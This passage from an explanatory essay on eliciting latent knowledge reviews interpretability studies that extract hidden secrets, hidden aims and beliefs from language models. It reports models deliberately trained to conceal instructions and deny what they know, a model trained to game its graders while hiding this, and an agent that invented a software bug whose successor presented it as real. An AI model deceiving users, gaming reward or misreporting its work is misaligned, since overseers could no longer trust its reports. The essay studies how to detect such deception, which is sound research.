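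A larger study by the same group, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two kinds of secret. One model followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal. Another gave advice suited to a woman (or, in a second version, a man) while denying that it knew the user's gender. Its training set contained 500 questions on subjects such as health, where the user's gender affects the best answer, and more than ten times as many unrelated conversations. The unrelated conversations were meant to keep the secret from dominating the model's activity, which would have made it unrealistically easy to find.

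Before trying to extract the secrets, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models used them. For example, they gave the gender model questions with two answers, where the right choice depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as a model that had been told the secret, while untrained models did little better than chance. The trained models therefore met Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use.

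The researchers then gave the results of each extraction method to an auditor, a smaller language model that had to guess the secret. Many methods improved its guesses. The best ones used only text, changing the passage that the model with the secret had to continue. Methods that read internal activity also beat simple baselines in every setting, but by less. Full access to a network's internals therefore wasn't an advantage in itself, at least with these tools and with secrets added by a short period of training.

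These experiments test whether an auditor's guess matches the premise the model acts on, not whether that premise is true. The model that "knows" the user is female would give the same advice to a man, and an auditor who guessed "female" would still be right about the secret. The premise is a belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense even if it is false. The researchers rank the extraction methods by usefulness, meaning how well they help the auditor guess the secret. That usefulness depends on the secret being what the researchers say it is.

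Some later work reports high success rates on less artificial cases. *MechELK* (2026), which combines several ways of reading and altering a network's activity, claims to identify latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output is wrong or evasive. A wrong answer can also come from ignorance, so the meaning of that figure depends on how one establishes that the model knew the right answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, instead of training a separate program to read its activity. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, but its training must still favour reporting what the model knows over reporting what people would accept.

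### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to read internal activity without first choosing what to look for. A network processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers, h, carries its work so far. A small change to h at an early layer alters the numbers at the final layer, which determine the network's next words. The researchers measured these effects on 1,000 texts and averaged them:

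J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(early).

Multiplying h by J and passing the result to the network's normal output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the current activity makes the model more likely to say at some point, on average across many contexts. Averaging picks out concepts that the model could put into words if the occasion arose, including ones it isn't about to mention.

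In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it scored highly in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the part of the model's activity that stood for "spider" with the part that would stand for "ant", and its answer changed from 8 to 6.

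The altered answer, six legs, is factually wrong for an animal that spins webs. Gurnee and colleagues count it as a success because a model representing "ant" should give that answer. On 50 questions of this type, the exchange produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in a smaller model. These figures measure whether a state plays the role of a belief, which accuracy on ordinary questions can't show.

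Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out how many legs it has. If the exchange had worked only because the pattern for "spider" already contains some of the pattern for "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

Other experiments complicate the idea that a model has a single belief on each subject. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. When asked, the model said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

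The model's reports imply that it thought the passage was French, but its writing implies that it thought the passage was Spanish. An owner who asked such a system about her diamond might get a sincere answer from the part that produces reports, while the part that chose the actions relied on different information. If honesty is agreement between statement and belief, we still need to decide which part's information counts as the system's belief. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all of a model's reasoning passes through the words it is ready to say, and they note that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them.

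They also tested whether the method would reveal a hidden aim. Other researchers had trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that graded its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes because those systems supposedly scored such recipes higher, and to conceal this from users. At the start of the model's replies, the method often ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" It never ranked either word in the top 25 for a model without the hidden aim.

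This is a striking result, but Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. Most of the words on the list were ones like "chat" and "assistant", and someone who didn't know the aim might have passed over the other two. The method also gives only separate words. If a list contained "diamond" and "stolen", the model might believe that the diamond was stolen, or it might be considering that possibility and rejecting it.

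Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to make a model more honest. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarize progress after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts that training had added to the model's activity, the score rose to 0.22. The graders could score these reports because they knew the bug was fake.

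### From easy questions to hard ones

In every experiment described here, someone also knew the truth, whether that was which reviews were positive, where Bob's answers were wrong, what the poverty rate was or which secret a model was keeping. Researchers need such knowledge to score a method, but the owner of the vault needs the method most when nobody knows the answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein explain why a probe's success on questions with known answers doesn't show that it will succeed on others. A good test set has to consist of settled facts, so it can't include "string theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity", because nobody can supply the right answer. But settled facts are also accepted by scientists and easy to check online. A probe for "accepted by scientists" would therefore score as well as a probe for truth on every usable test, and the two would disagree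 only on questions where scientists are wrong.

Coherence can be tested even on some questions whose answers nobody knows. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so a probe that gives both a probability of 0.9 has made a mistake. Passing this test doesn't show that a probe is good, because a probe that always favours "even" can also pass.

Researchers can measure how well a method extends from easy questions to hard ones by training it only on questions that a beginner could answer, then testing it on questions that only an expert could. The method has no access to the experts' answers, so the hard questions are effectively unlabelled. If performance stays high as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions widens, that is evidence that the method will also work on questions slightly beyond what the experts know.

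In Mallen and colleagues' models that err for Bob, the best probe's score fell from 89% to 75% when the test questions were harder than any it had trained on. Peter Hase and colleagues found a smaller loss when they tested language models' own answers in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). Models that learned from third-grade questions did almost as well on college questions as models that learned from college questions.

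Both results count against the view that a method trained on easy cases will fail on hard ones, but they don't show which rule the method has learned. Hase and colleagues' models had already been trained on a great deal of college-level text, so the easy examples may only have taught them what kind of answer to give. In both studies, some people could answer the hard questions. A reporter that gave the best answer available to human experts would therefore have passed, just as the ELK report's improved simulator passes by checking all 100 weaknesses that a person could think of.

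Researchers can narrow this gap by using labellers who make known mistakes. If beginners label the training questions and experts score the test, a method that had learned to say what beginners think would fail on the questions beginners get wrong. Repeating this with increasingly skilled labellers would show whether methods tend to reproduce their labellers' beliefs or report the facts. The scorers would always have to know more than the labellers, so applying the results to questions beyond any expert would still be an extrapolation.

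Language models may also be a poor guide to that last step because they learn mainly from what people write. Where every writer is mistaken, representing the truth does little to help a model predict the next sentence. But if a theft that no one suspects will change tomorrow's camera images, representing the theft helps a model trained on camera footage predict them.

Forecasts are one way to test a probe on questions that nobody can answer yet. Researchers could record what the probe reads from a model about next year's events, then score it a year later. Experts would not know the answers when the reading was taken, so a probe that beat their forecasts would have to be tracking something other than their beliefs. This works only for questions whose answers eventually become known, which excludes cases such as a glass copy that nobody ever detects.
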